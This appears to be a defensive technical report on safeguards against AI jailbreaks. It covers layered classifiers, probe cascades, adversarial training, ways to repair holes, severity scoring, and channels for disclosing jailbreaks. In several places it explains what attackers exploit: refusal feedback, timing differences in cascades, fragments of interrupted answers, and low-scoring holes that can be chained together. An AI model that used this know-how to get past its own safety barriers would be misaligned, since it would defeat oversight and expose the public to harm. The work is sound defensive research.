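| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker models and train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has all of them except collusion between models. These three techniques are also the easiest to add to current training methods, so a developer who combines them for convenience gets very little variety. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only weakness they clearly share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations, which could defeat six of the seven techniques.

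The table lists possible common causes but not their probabilities, so it can't provide a correlation for the joint-miss formula. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some entries are open to dispute. For example, they count iterated amplification as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, but they say in their discussion that both could happen.

An operator can draw up the same kind of table for barriers in an afternoon, with barriers as the rows and conditions as the columns. The conditions might include an unfamiliar language, harmful content in an image, a leaked policy or a faulty settings file. Two barriers that fail under the same conditions are unlikely to make a good pair.

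### Choosing the barrier that adds most

The best barrier to add is the one that stops the most attacks that the existing barriers miss, even if another scores higher on its own. To measure this, Yang formed all four possible groups of three judges and, for each group, counted the dangerous actions that all three missed and an additional barrier caught. The table shows the sum of the four counts, with requests for human review counted as misses.

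| Added barrier | Dangerous actions it misses alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The fixed rules with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge were about equally accurate alone, but the rules caught four times as many actions that the other judges missed. The cloud rules improved the rule set's own score by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because the judges were already catching those cases. The rules' advantage depends partly on whether a request for human review counts as a catch. If it does, the rules add 31 actions and a fourth judge adds 21. Counting these requests makes sense only if a person reviews them in time.

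Another operator can choose a barrier in a similar way:

1. Run an adaptive test on the current stack and keep the attacks that get through.
2. Try each candidate barrier on those attacks and count how many it stops.
3. Count the harmless requests that the candidate blocks and the current stack doesn't.
4. Install the best candidate and run a new adaptive test on the whole stack.

Suppose 100 attacks get past the current barriers, and one more barrier can be added. Barrier A stops 95% of attacks overall but only 30 of these 100. Barrier B stops 60% overall but 70 of these 100. B is the better choice despite its lower overall rate, because adding it leaves 30 successful attacks, while adding A leaves 70.

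The fourth step is necessary because the saved attacks were developed against the old stack. They are a static test of the new barrier, so the barrier will probably look stronger than it is. The new test should include more than one kind of attack, since the classifier on Vicuna seemed nearly perfect until the researchers tried another kind.

The count in the second step should include only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but made almost no difference to the number of harmful answers, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway.

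When barriers overlap, they catch fewer attacks together, but they also wrongly block fewer harmless requests. If two barriers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% if they block the same requests and 2% if they block different ones. A barrier that works very differently from the rest may catch the most attacks that the others miss, but it may also frustrate the most users whose requests the others would allow.

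A new barrier should also be compared with changing the threshold of an existing one. In Karne's test of gpt-oss-safeguard, a lower threshold cut misses from 44% to 34% but added 80 false blocks per 10,000 harmless requests. A second barrier that adds as many false blocks is worth installing only if it brings misses below 34%.

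## How can a specific barrier be made harder to get past?

Operators can often repair a weak barrier instead of adding another behind it. Many of the public measurements of such repairs come from Anthropic, which rebuilt its classifiers several times in 2025 and 2026 and paid people to attack each version. Those attackers could adapt to the barrier, while some other repairs have been tested only against fixed attacks.

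### Training a classifier from a written policy

A classifier learns from examples, but developers have few real examples of people seeking help with a chemical weapon. Sharma and colleagues generated examples from a written policy, which they call a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Without the permitted content, the classifier might learn to block chemistry in general.

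The training has four steps:

1. A model with no refusal training writes requests in every category of the policy, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and puts some of them into the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
4. The developers train the classifiers on all this material and on a large pool of harmless requests.

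If a new threat appears, the developers can revise the policy and generate new examples.

Anthropic tested a prototype against attackers who could adapt. About 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking it, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but nobody found such a jailbreak. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for any commercial service.

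A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In a static test on generated jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Compute use rose by 23.7%, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though that increase could be due to chance. The team had chosen thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak data, so the 4.4% may be somewhat too low.

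In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind. For five days, none of the 339 participants got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Still, a similar system had stopped over 95% of a fixed set of attacks, and this one lasted less than a week against people who could keep trying.

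### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 design used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, so an attacker could hide the harm in the connection between request and answer. When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack this design again, they found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

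The exchange classifier that replaced this pair first checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always together with the request. The researchers didn't have to train it specially, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. They later added checks that run before it and use less compute. The table shows each design's results against adaptive attacks.

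| Design | Computing cost of the barrier | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

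The exchange classifier had less than half the older design's rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong and every attempt had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The same calculation gives about 15% for the last design in the table. The designs also protected different models, and some of the questions and rewards changed between tests. The improvement is plausible because the new design addresses a known weakness, but these results alone aren't enough to establish it.

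The last design's refusal rate of 0.05% is also only about a third lower than that of the older design in the table. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop because it compares the rate with the original system's, for which it uses the 2025 figure of 0.38%.

An exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, is exposed to text written by the attacker, so one misleading request could defeat the checks on both. For this reason, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI with the UK's AI Security Institute, kept its output classifier from seeing the request. An operator can use both kinds of classifier, at extra cost. Anthropic's testers found one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

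Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An operator can't count on this effect, though, since the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability.

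### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and a lighter one makes too many mistakes to block exchanges on its own. A cascade combines the two: the lighter classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the strong classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra compute instead of causing a refusal.

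The last design in the table uses an activation probe as its first stage. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would have meant about 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 with the whole system would take roughly 1% more computing.

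The probe also contributes to the final decision:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. An attack that fools the text classifier into a score of −1 but gets +2 from the probe has a final score of 0.65, so the system still blocks it. In a static test on about 7,000 saved exchanges, combining a probe with a text classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe added more new information than a second text classifier did.

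Training such a probe is awkward because the label covers the whole exchange, while a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. They then give each position t in the text a weight that depends on its averaged score sₜ:

weight of position t = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

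A position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe therefore learns mostly from the passages it scores as harmful, and isn't penalised for giving a harmless opening a low score. On the saved exchanges, the best version of the probe, used alone, let about 1.4% of attacks through. It also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did.

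Kramár and colleagues at Google use a slightly different version with two thresholds. The system allows requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold and blocks those above the upper one. Only requests in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing about 8% of cases to Flash led to fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report a combination that made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. All of these tests were static.

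The same researchers also fixed a weakness in how the probe handles long inputs. The simple probe averages its score over the whole text, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens makes up a ten-thousandth of the average in a million-token input. It missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. A new probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with more weight on the most relevant tokens, and uses the highest window's score. The new probe missed 3% of the attacks, but false alarms on long harmless inputs rose from 0.5% to 1.2%.

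However, an attack that gets a low score from the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier. If a probe sends 98% of attacks to the classifier, and the classifier stops 95% of those, the cascade stops 93.1%. Even a perfect classifier couldn't raise that above 98%. Google's new probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 42% of harmful requests that another model had reworded, about twice as many as Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues call this second set adaptive, but the other model wrote each prompt once, without feedback from the probe, so real adaptive attackers could do better. The researchers also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

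Anthropic argues that a model's internal signals are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. That may be true of ordinary users, but McKenzie and colleagues cite research by Bailey and colleagues in which attacks got past activation monitors too. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's earlier two-stage design, which had no probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

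### Stopping an answer partway

Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it. An output classifier that waits for the end will act too late, unless the service hides every answer until it is complete. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, after each token, whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful. The system in effect uses the highest estimate so far:

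running score after t tokens = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₜ

Here p₁ to pₜ are the estimated probabilities of harm after each token. Once the running score exceeds the threshold, the answer stops. Training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, so the researchers start by training on the separate estimates and gradually shift to the highest one.

They also measured what the output classifier added, using a saved sample of attack prompts. The attack success rate was about 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. This static test measures the output classifier as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from stopping early.

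In OpenAI's version, an alarm from a probe pauses the answer until a separate check returns a result. A false alarm then briefly delays the answer instead of ending it, so OpenAI can use a more sensitive probe. The company has to train and tune the probes separately for each model because internal signals differ between models. The AI Security Institute's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in the system that included this pause, so it doesn't stop a skilled adaptive attacker.

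Stopping an answer also leaves the user with whatever they have already read. McKenzie and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to combine the beginnings of several interrupted answers. In Anthropic's prototype test, a faulty connection between the classifier and the display let participants receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged the answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to this fault. An operator can reduce the leak by displaying each passage only after the classifier has checked it, which adds a small delay to every answer.

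### Widening the safety margin

Attackers look for requests that are just harmless enough to get through, and a wider safety margin leaves fewer of them. The operator can widen the margin quickly by lowering a threshold or extending the list of forbidden content, but the barrier will then block more of users' legitimate requests.

Tests of Anthropic's 2025 systems suggest that a wide margin helps, since the prototype that refused 44% of traffic survived more than 3,000 hours of attacks. But the prototype also had larger classifiers than the later version, and participants in the public demonstration faced different questions, so the tests can't show how much of the prototype's strength came from its margin.

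Training a classifier better may help more than widening its margin. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved classifier on prompts saved from the attacks on the prototype. It let fewer of them through than the prototype did, while refusing only about 1.74% of traffic. The comparison favours the improved classifier, because the attackers had developed those prompts against the prototype.

OpenAI reports a tenfold increase in blocked cybersecurity activity for GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the additional blocks affect harmless users. The company plans to narrow its safety margin as it learns from real use. Starting with a wide margin and narrowing it later makes sense when the harm could be severe, because a company can't undo a serious attack the way it can correct a mistaken block.

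Limiting the margin to the most dangerous subjects means it affects far fewer requests. Suppose 1% of a service's requests concern biology. Blocking an extra fifth of those would affect 0.2% of all requests, while the same margin on every subject would affect 20%. OpenAI's restrictions are similarly narrow. They cover, for example, troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, and vetted researchers can apply for an exemption.

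No affordable margin stops a harmful request that looks entirely ordinary to the classifier, a limit that Karne's test of Latent Guard illustrates.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a barrier on attacks designed to defeat it. For a classifier, the developer labels the attacks as harmful and adds them to the training examples. The developer rewards the main model for refusing the attacks. Some researchers instead disturb the model's internal signals during training, which can prepare it for attacks that nobody has written yet.

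The third step of Anthropic's recipe, in which a model invents attacks, is a form of adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers generally caught more attacks in a static test when the training data included more kinds of rewording.

There is less evidence for the main model. McKenzie and colleagues noted in 2025 that the major developers were not publicly known to have adopted the adversarial training methods that researchers had proposed for models. They suggested this might be because the methods cause excessive refusals and are complicated to implement. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5.6 models against jailbreaks. The table compares Sol with its predecessor on fixed sets of prompts, with no other barrier active.

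| Prompts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from real use: safe responses | 92.8% | 98.1% |
| Most severe biology: safe responses | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Harmless advanced biology: no needless refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% |

Sol improved in cybersecurity. In biology, it became much less likely to refuse harmless requests but slightly more likely to give unsafe answers. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so these differences can't be attributed to adversarial training. None of the three results comes from a test in which attackers adapted to the model's defenses.

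A barrier trained on known attacks may still fail against an unfamiliar one. A model that writes attacks from descriptions of existing techniques will mostly produce variations on them. A better method would be to run the attacks against the current barrier, train it on those that succeed, and repeat, so that each round targets the remaining weaknesses. Each new version needs testing to see whether old attacks work again, whether it wrongly blocks more harmless requests, and how well it handles attack families left out of the training.

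### Giving the attacker less feedback

Adaptive attackers depend on information about why they failed, as the benchmark by Jain and colleagues showed. McKenzie and colleagues built a stack from open models that reduced the success rate of a standard attack to 0%, but testing aimed at its separate parts defeated it in 71% of cases. The stack blocked 15% of harmless requests, so even a wide safety margin hadn't protected it. The researchers make five recommendations to developers in the study and its summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025):

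- Make every refusal look the same, whichever part of the stack caused it. For example, the main model can write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
- Keep response times consistent by running a blocked request through the remaining stages anyway.
- Keep the production classifiers private, and don't release close relatives as open models or offer them through a separate moderation service.
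- Make the production classifiers clearly different from public ones, by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model.
- Test the stack with attacks designed to defeat several layers.

The last recommendation doesn't reduce feedback, but without such a test a developer could mistake the 0% for real strength.

The researchers also tested attacks developed on a different stack, without feedback about which part of the target had blocked them. These attacks succeeded 33% of the time, so a stack can fail even when the attacker learns very little about it. The drop from 71% to 33% doesn't measure how much secrecy helps, because the two tests differed in more than feedback.

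Uniform refusals make a service less helpful. An honest user who doesn't know what triggered a block can't easily rephrase the request, and an agent that receives no reason from its action gate can't look for a safer approach. An operator might give reasons for low-risk blocks and withhold them where a successful attack would be dangerous.

Running blocked requests through the remaining stages takes little extra compute if the service blocks only 0.05% of its traffic. Timing is a harder problem in a cascade. An exchange that goes to the second stage may take noticeably longer, and the attacker would then know that the first stage had flagged it. Sending every exchange to the second stage would hide this, but in Anthropic's system it would multiply that stage's work by about 18 and cancel most of the compute savings. Adding a short delay to every exchange would take less compute, but users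 would notice it.

Attackers will always find out whether they got a usable answer. Withholding all other feedback slows their search for a way past the barrier and uses up more of the attempts an account gets before the operator bans it.

### The repairs compared

The results in the table come from different systems and different kinds of attack, so they don't rank the repairs.

| Repair | Static result | Adaptive result | Main cost | What an attacker could still exploit |
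|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier from a written policy | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computing | Attacks unlike the generated examples |
| Reading question and answer together | None reported here | 2 high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 | 50% more computing than separate classifiers | A request that misleads the classifier about both |
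| Probe first, then a stronger classifier | Fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at a fiftieth of the cost | 1 high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | About 1% more computing, 0.05% of traffic refused | Attacks to which the probe gives a low score |
| Stopping an answer partway | Attack success fell from 2% to 0.5% with an output classifier | No separate result | Short delays | Text already displayed |
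| Wider safety margin | No separate result | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, with 44% of traffic refused | False blocks | Harmful requests that look ordinary |
| Adversarial training | More attacks caught with more varied training data | No separate result | Repeated retraining, possibly more refusals | New kinds of attack |
| Less feedback | No separate result | 71% success with feedback, 33% for a different attack without it | Less helpful refusals, some delay | Seeing whether an attack worked |

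## What should happen when a new hole is found?

Even a well-repaired barrier will probably let through an attack that its builders didn't expect. The harm then depends partly on how long the hole stays open:

harm ≈ successful uses per day × days open × harm per use

The time a hole is open includes the days before the operator learns about it. If attackers use a hole for 60 days before anyone reports it, cutting the repair time from ten days to two shortens the total only from 70 days to 62. Finding holes early can therefore matter more than fixing them quickly. When using a hole once could cause a catastrophe, even a two-day repair may come too late.

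### The repair cycle

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain way of framing requests makes a coding assistant help with a cyberattack it should refuse. The operator then has eight things to do.

1. Receive the report. Someone with the authority to act reads it promptly and asks for the exact inputs, the model version and the product involved.
2. Reproduce it. Outputs vary, so a few failed tries prove little. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The operator also tries the attack on its other products and checks that every barrier was running.
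3. Judge its severity. This depends on what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the attack works for, and how easily other people could use it.
4. Apply a temporary limit. The operator can lower a classifier's threshold for one subject, send certain requests to a weaker model, turn off a tool or withdraw the model. The limit needs an end date, or it may stay in place simply because nobody reviews it.
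5. Fix the class of failure as well as the reported example. This requires finding out why the attack got through. A classifier that has never seen a certain file type needs training on that file type, not just on one file.
6. Retest with fresh variants that the people making the repair haven't seen.
7. Measure new false blocks, especially in related subjects. If debugging questions make up 5% of traffic and the repair blocks 2% of them, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but programmers lose one debugging question in fifty.
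8. Watch for recurrence. The operator adds the attack to the tests that run before every update, and searches stored conversations for people who used it before the report arrived.

The order can change. If the attack might expose something very dangerous, the temporary limit should come before anyone has finished reproducing it.

### Blocking one example or the whole class

The quickest repair is to block the reported wording, which stops people who copy it but not people who reword it. Rerunning the reported attack can't reveal this weakness, because the repair blocks that exact wording.

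Testing a retrained classifier on attack variants held out of its training data can reveal whether the fix covers little beyond the examples it was trained on. Withholding whole attack families reveals thin coverage before release in the same way. Suppose the classifier blocks the original attack every time and 96% of the variants in its training data, but only 45 of 100 variants that a different person wrote. The original weakness is then still largely open.

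*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a developer could repair a barrier after seeing very few attacks. The researchers used six attack methods against GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind an input classifier. The developer saw as few as one successful attack per method. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per method, with different harmful requests, and the researchers used these to build five kinds of repair.

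Retraining the classifier on the imitations worked best. On average, it cut the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. If both kinds had started with the same success rate, the altered ones would now succeed about 16 times as often. A filter made of text patterns also cut the success rate of the original methods more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on altered versions than the classifier did. When the classifier was retrained without the imitations, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with about 1.3% with them.

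A developer would probably get worse results than these in practice. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so the test was static, and they assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. The retrained classifier caused few new false blocks, but the harmless requests used to train and test it came from the same filtered collection of ChatGPT conversations, so this is weak evidence of how often it would block a security engineer. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the repair method may design attacks around it, and that rapid response is poorly suited to cases where one harmful answer can do great damage.

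Anthropic soon also trained classifiers on imitated attacks before release. Mrinank Sharma, one of the researchers, went on to lead this work, called Constitutional Classifiers. But developers who prepare for known attacks still have to respond to new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a classifier while its newest model was off the market.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer barriers, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was open to the public, so Anthropic relied on barriers to keep the public from using the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic considered greater than any other model's.

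Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it suspended both models for everyone.

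According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that holding every developer to this standard would practically stop new releases.

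Officials had a reasonable case for acting first, because three days after release they couldn't be sure how far the technique reached, and Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its barriers. But the limit was far broader than the reported problem. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although the reported bypass was of Fable 5's barriers. Sending all requests to find software flaws to a weaker model would have disrupted users much less, though it would have relied on a classifier to recognise those requests just after someone had got past one.

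The standard also looks inconsistent. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol that were broader than anything reported for Fable 5, and OpenAI released Sol after working to fix them.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

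### Who vouches for the repair?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier the company trained. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the barriers, and Tom's Hardware reports that they did so before the government lifted the controls.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
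| It wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging | Anthropic, without a figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic |
| All eight other models tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic |
| The old and new barriers are both "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI, according to Anthropic |

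As Anthropic words it, CAISI's endorsement covers the general strength of the barriers, but not the 99% figure or the comparison with weaker models.

The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tries or a success rate for new variants, so readers can't tell from the figure whether the fix covers the whole class of failure. Anthropic says that in the cases outside the 99%, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

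The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little danger, but it is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced more dangerous outputs from Fable 5 on harder tasks. To find out, testers could try the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and the weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but gives no results from a test of this kind.

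Fable 5 now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the repair itself prevented little direct harm. The new classifier is useful mainly if it also stops attempts to extend the technique to more dangerous work, and it wrongly blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

Anthropic has made some changes that could speed up the next repair. It keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says has hurt its relationships with customers. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has promised to begin temporary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. It will also let the government test new barriers independently.

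### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic describes three kinds of jailbreak, according to how much gets through:

- A minor jailbreak reaches only requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. An example is finding a flaw that common tools also find.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the barrier exists to stop.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

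Anthropic said that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor and that nobody had found a universal one. FAR.AI's later search, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, didn't find a universal one either.

The Amazon case is hard to place. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development among the high-risk uses, alongside breaking into systems. The company also says that it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. Code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw seems closer to these uses than to routine defensive work, which suggests a narrow harmful jailbreak. Anthropic's best reply is that much weaker models can write the same code. That concerns how much an attacker gains, which it makes sense to judge separately from what kind of request got through.

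### Scoring a jailbreak from 0 to 3

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a draft rating framework for cybersecurity jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores on each of the framework's four axes.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About the ability of a model with no barriers |
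| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two axes measure severity and the last two likelihood. The framework combines them into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most influence, because it limits how high or low the rating can go. A jailbreak with zero gain can still be harmful, but the operator should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings.

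A hypothetical jailbreak might let a model find software flaws and write malicious programs as well as it could without barriers. The jailbreak's scores can change even if the barrier stays the same.

| Stage | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers with privileged access find it, and an expert has to guide every attack | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone posts the technique online | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
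| Someone turns it into a program that novices can run | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A freely available model does the same work without a jailbreak | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the third stage, the jailbreak has the highest score on every axis and should count as critical. At the fourth, it no longer gives attackers anything new, so it ranks as a low priority in the framework. A leak can move a jailbreak from the first stage to the second overnight, so an operator should immediately start repairing any jailbreak with high gain and scope, even if it is still hard to find.

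Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, with nearly the same four axes and an overall level from 0 to 4, each level several times more serious than the last. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the systems defenders have used for two decades to score software flaws.

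The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on its draft in the meantime.

### What the score leaves out

Several holes with low scores can be dangerous together. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, and a model has three open holes that each help with a different step. Each hole works for only one task, so it scores 0 for scope. Reviewers who assess the holes separately may put all three at the bottom of the list, even though an attacker who knows all three can complete the attack.

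Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating when it combines with other open findings. They can't lower it below the calculated level. But scoring stops as soon as a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain, so reviewers may not check whether it combines with other findings.

The operator can reduce that risk by recording, for each open hole, which path to harm it affects and at which step. If every step on a path has an open hole, those holes deserve a high rating as a set. Closing any one of them may be enough to block the path, so the operator can start with the quickest repair, provided that attackers have no other way to complete that step.

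The same jailbreak can also do more damage in an office agent that can open customer records than in a chat app. Kumari reports in *Explained* Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone. A company that builds products on someone else's model therefore needs to assess severity itself, even if the model's developer has already published a score.

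None of the Forum's four axes counts how many developers a jailbreak affects. If it works on every company's model, a repair by one company may simply send attackers to another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, takes this into account:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works for + 0.30 × average fidelity of the answers)

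0DIN's example jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 6.95. If it affected only one vendor and two models, the score would fall to about 5.2. The formula leaves out whether the answers give an attacker anything they couldn't get from other tools.

### Can outsiders report a hole safely?

An operator can't fix a hole it doesn't know about, and people who find holes often have nowhere to report them. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal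 jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay researchers for finding jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the developer's judgement of how serious a finding is, without seeing the criteria. The agreement may also prevent them from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

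After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a different channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure. Their reason is that the weapons programme remains closed, even though the danger there is at least as great.

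They also suggest that developers may have legal reasons to ignore reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. That is a good argument for accepting reports, since a partial repair is better than none. But the 2024 experiment didn't test such repairs against adaptive attackers, so Google may still be right that a lasting fix takes longer.

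Secrecy does have a purpose, because if a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer can respond, anyone can use it. Software researchers traditionally wait out an embargo of a few months before publishing. That works less well for AI, because a published jailbreak may help attackers find variants even after the developer has blocked the original. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose that researchers publish only a general description after the repair, while confidentiality agreements continue to cover the full prompts and harmful answers. They also want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected developers.

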